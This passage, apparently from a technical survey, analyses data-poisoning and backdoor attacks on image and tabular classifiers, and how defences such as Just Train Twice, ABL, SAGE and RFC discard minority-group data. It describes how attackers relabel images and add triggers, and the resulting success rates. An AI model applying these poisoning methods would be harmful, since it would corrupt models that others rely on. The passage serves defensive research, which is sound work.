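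The comparison overstates the method's effect relative to ordinary training. By the published percentages, repeating the selected examples 50 times raises the poison from 1% of the training data to about 7.5%. The version with a success rate of 0.3% repeats only genuine examples, which dilutes the poison to about 0.16%. Ordinary training would leave the poison at 1%, and its success rate could lie anywhere between those of the two versions.

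The test of the subpopulation attack on CelebA includes ordinary training as a baseline. With 1% poison, accuracy on the targeted group fell by 14.1% under Just Train Twice and by 0.1% under ordinary training. With 2%, the losses were 46.8% and 0.3%. Just Train Twice was still worth using at 1% poison, since its worst-group accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 45.0% for ordinary training. At 2%, this advantage had almost disappeared (48.2% against 45.6%).

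On Waterbirds, the effect on the backdoor was smaller. Its success rate was 20.4% with Just Train Twice and 15.8% with GEORGE, compared with at most 0.5% when neither method boosted the poison.

The attack's success also depends on which images the attacker relabels. When the poison consisted of blond men with the trigger and the label "not blond", the success rate on CelebA was only 0.1%. Models often mistake blond men for dark-haired ones anyway, so the false label is easy to learn and Just Train Twice is unlikely to repeat those images in training. But an attacker does not need to know about the groups, because poison drawn from a whole class, without regard to gender, succeeded at least 90.7% of the time.

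Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also combined the two kinds of method on Waterbirds, using EPIc to mark suspected poison so that Just Train Twice would not repeat it. Bringing attack success below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points.

### How strong the impossibility result is

The same paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a method that selects examples by their loss cannot pick out a minority without also picking out poison. Suppose there are two classes, and let q be the average probability that a first model gives to the correct label in a group. If an attacker flips the labels of that group's examples, the model gives the false labels an average probability of 1 − q.

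The attacker flips examples from the group with the highest average, q*. The proof assumes that q* is also higher than the average for any set of flipped examples, so q* > 1 − q, or equivalently 1 − q* < q, for every group. The model therefore gives the poison's labels a lower average probability than the labels of any genuine group, however small.

This covers only averages. To reach individual examples, the theorem assumes that the probabilities for the poison and for the genuine group are independent and have the same standard deviation σ. If their means are μₚ and μ𝒸, a genuine example has a lower loss than a poisoned one with probability above 1 − ε whenever

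σ ≤ √(1/√(1 − ε) − 1) × (μ𝒸 − μₚ) / 2.

For a 95% guarantee, σ can be at most about 8% of the distance between the means. If the model gives correct labels in the minority an average probability of 40% and the poison's labels 5%, that limit is 2.8 percentage points. Even for a 50% guarantee, the limit is only about 11 points. A model that gets some members of a group right and others wrong will usually have a much wider spread of probabilities, so the theorem guarantees little for most real minorities.

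Its conclusion is also narrower than the word "impossibility" suggests. If the poison reliably has a higher loss than the minority, loss separates the two. Boosting every example above a loss threshold still fails, because any threshold low enough to include the minority also includes the poison. Discarding the examples with the highest losses and boosting those with the next highest could succeed, but the method would need to know how much poison there was. The theorem also covers only flipped labels without a trigger, and a trigger can make poison easier to learn.

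### Defences that look for easy examples

Some defences assume that a consistent trigger makes poison easier to learn than genuine data, so they target the examples that the model learns fastest. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect such defences to spare minority data, but to fail when an attacker adds too little poison for the model to learn it quickly.

Looking for easy examples is also risky when the data contain little or no poison. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) isolates the examples that a model learns fastest and then trains the model to forget them. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran ABL on 50 CIFAR-10 models that were trained with at most ten poisoned images and had no working backdoor. ABL destroyed 41 of them, probably because the easiest examples in clean data are typical members of their class, and the model needs those examples.

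They also ran seven other defences on models without a backdoor, which lowered average accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 points. Developers usually treat such losses as a side effect of removing a backdoor, but these models had none. The same control would help with single classes. For example, in the study by Song and colleagues, the target class lost 52 points to adversarial neuron pruning, and the control would show whether it would lose accuracy even without a backdoor.

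### Verified reference data

Other defences compare the training data with a small reference set that someone has checked. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect these to discard minority data as well, because a reference set usually has the same mix of groups as the training data. A random sample of 100 CelebA images has a 40% chance of containing no blond man. The researchers suggest balancing the reference set by group but did not test this.

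Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested how class balance among verified clean images affects their defence. It compares each training image with a few verified clean and poisoned images, and flags it if it is more similar to the poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the defence wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images when the verified clean images were balanced by class, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when they were not. Balance mattered more than the number of verified images. The same may hold for groups within a class, but balancing by group requires someone to identify the groups and find enough members of each.

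The checking also has to be reliable. Han and colleagues describe earlier work in which one poisoned image in a reference set of 100 made a detector perform worse than random guessing. In the same work, professional inspectors missed over 86% of the poisoned images with altered pixels but correct labels.

Class imbalance can make a defence discard majority data as well as minority data, and a reference set does not prevent false alarms. ASSET, a detector that uses one, wrongly flagged 53.1% of clean images when Lin and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits with an imbalance ratio of 10. Another detector, SCALE-UP, wrongly flagged 84.3% at a ratio of 100. The nine rare digits make up about 8% of the images at that ratio, so SCALE-UP must also have flagged at least 83% of the images of the common digit.

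### Searching within each subgroup

A defence can also look for poison inside each subgroup, so that it compares members of a small group only with each other. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) does this for linear classifiers with a method called Robust Fair Classification (RFC).

For every combination of class and group, RFC finds the direction in which the records vary most. It treats the records furthest out at each end, about a tenth of the subgroup, as possible poison. It then retrains the classifier without each of these sets in turn, and permanently removes the set whose removal gives the best score on clean validation data. This score rewards accuracy and penalises a gap between groups above a fixed tolerance. RFC then repeats the process.

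A theorem in the paper helps explain why the search should be local. It assumes that the genuine records follow a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of at most σ in any direction. If there are K genuine records for every poisoned one, the poison stands out on average when its centre is more than (K + 1) / √(K − 1) × σ from the centre of the genuine records. That distance is about 10σ for 100 poisoned records among 9,900 genuine ones, but about 3.5σ if all 100 are in a subgroup with 900 genuine records. The distance grows without limit as the poison approaches half of the subgroup, the point at which no automatic defence can work according to the theorem about subpopulation attacks.

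Xu and colleagues tested RFC on the Adult dataset, using classifiers trained for equal opportunity, which here means recognising the same share of high earners among women as among men. The table shows results under F-Attack, which targets classifiers trained for fairness, with poison equal to 10% of the clean data. Each cell gives accuracy, then the equal opportunity gap.

| Attack | No defence | SEVER | RFC |
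|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7%, 3.7 points | 81.2%, 4.0 points | 81.1%, 4.1 points |
| F-Attack, poison marked female | 76.9%, 3.4 points | 77.8%, 5.5 points | 80.3%, 5.0 points |
| F-Attack, poison marked male | 79.6%, 19.6 points | 77.3%, 6.3 points | 80.8%, 4.8 points |
| F-Attack adapted to evade RFC | 79.9%, 20.1 points | 77.2%, 4.4 points | 80.9%, 4.9 points |

RFC kept accuracy within 1.4 points of the undefended, unpoisoned classifier under all three attacks, and the gap stayed at 5 points or less. SEVER also kept the gap fairly small but lost about 4 points of accuracy. On COMPAS, RFC was 3 to 4 points more accurate than SEVER under the two main versions of F-Attack at the same dose. The researchers did not add poison to the smallest group in COMPAS, Hispanic defendants.

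These results are encouraging, but they do not show how many genuine records RFC discarded from each group. The method also needs group labels and a clean validation set with enough people from each group.

### Counting false alarms by group

Few tests of defences report which genuine examples the defences discard. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) is typical. It uses overall accuracy, attack success and a rating that combines them. The rating counts half of any loss in overall accuracy. If a defence lowered accuracy on blond men by 14.3 points and didn't affect anyone else, the rating would fall by less than a tenth of a point out of 100. *FIDA* leaves each group's false-positive rate under backdoor defences to future work.

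*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for image-text pairs that automatically determines how much data to remove. Across 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean pairs. But on an equal mix of two sources with no poison, it removed 5.73% of one source and 41.42% of the other, a difference hidden by the overall rate of about 24%. The test compared data sources, not groups of people, but a group that appears mostly in one source would lose data in the same way.

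*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, by Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), reports a similar bias in a filter that removes unusual examples to protect privacy. On a coloured version of the MNIST digits, the filter removed examples from minority groups more often than other examples. They consider this partly true by definition, since the filter is meant to remove outliers, and report that the effect was mild when the minority was large enough or the filter removed few examples.

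In the October 2026 review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues recommend measuring the false-positive rate of such screening within benign subgroups, because a high rate can exclude genuine members of an unusual group. A developer could do this by running the filter on trusted data and counting what it discards from each group. Small groups again limit the precision. With 56 images, as for waterbirds on land, a measured false-positive rate of 10% has a standard error of 4 points. That is precise enough to rule out a rate like the 41% in the *TraceGuard* test, but not to tell 10% from 15%.
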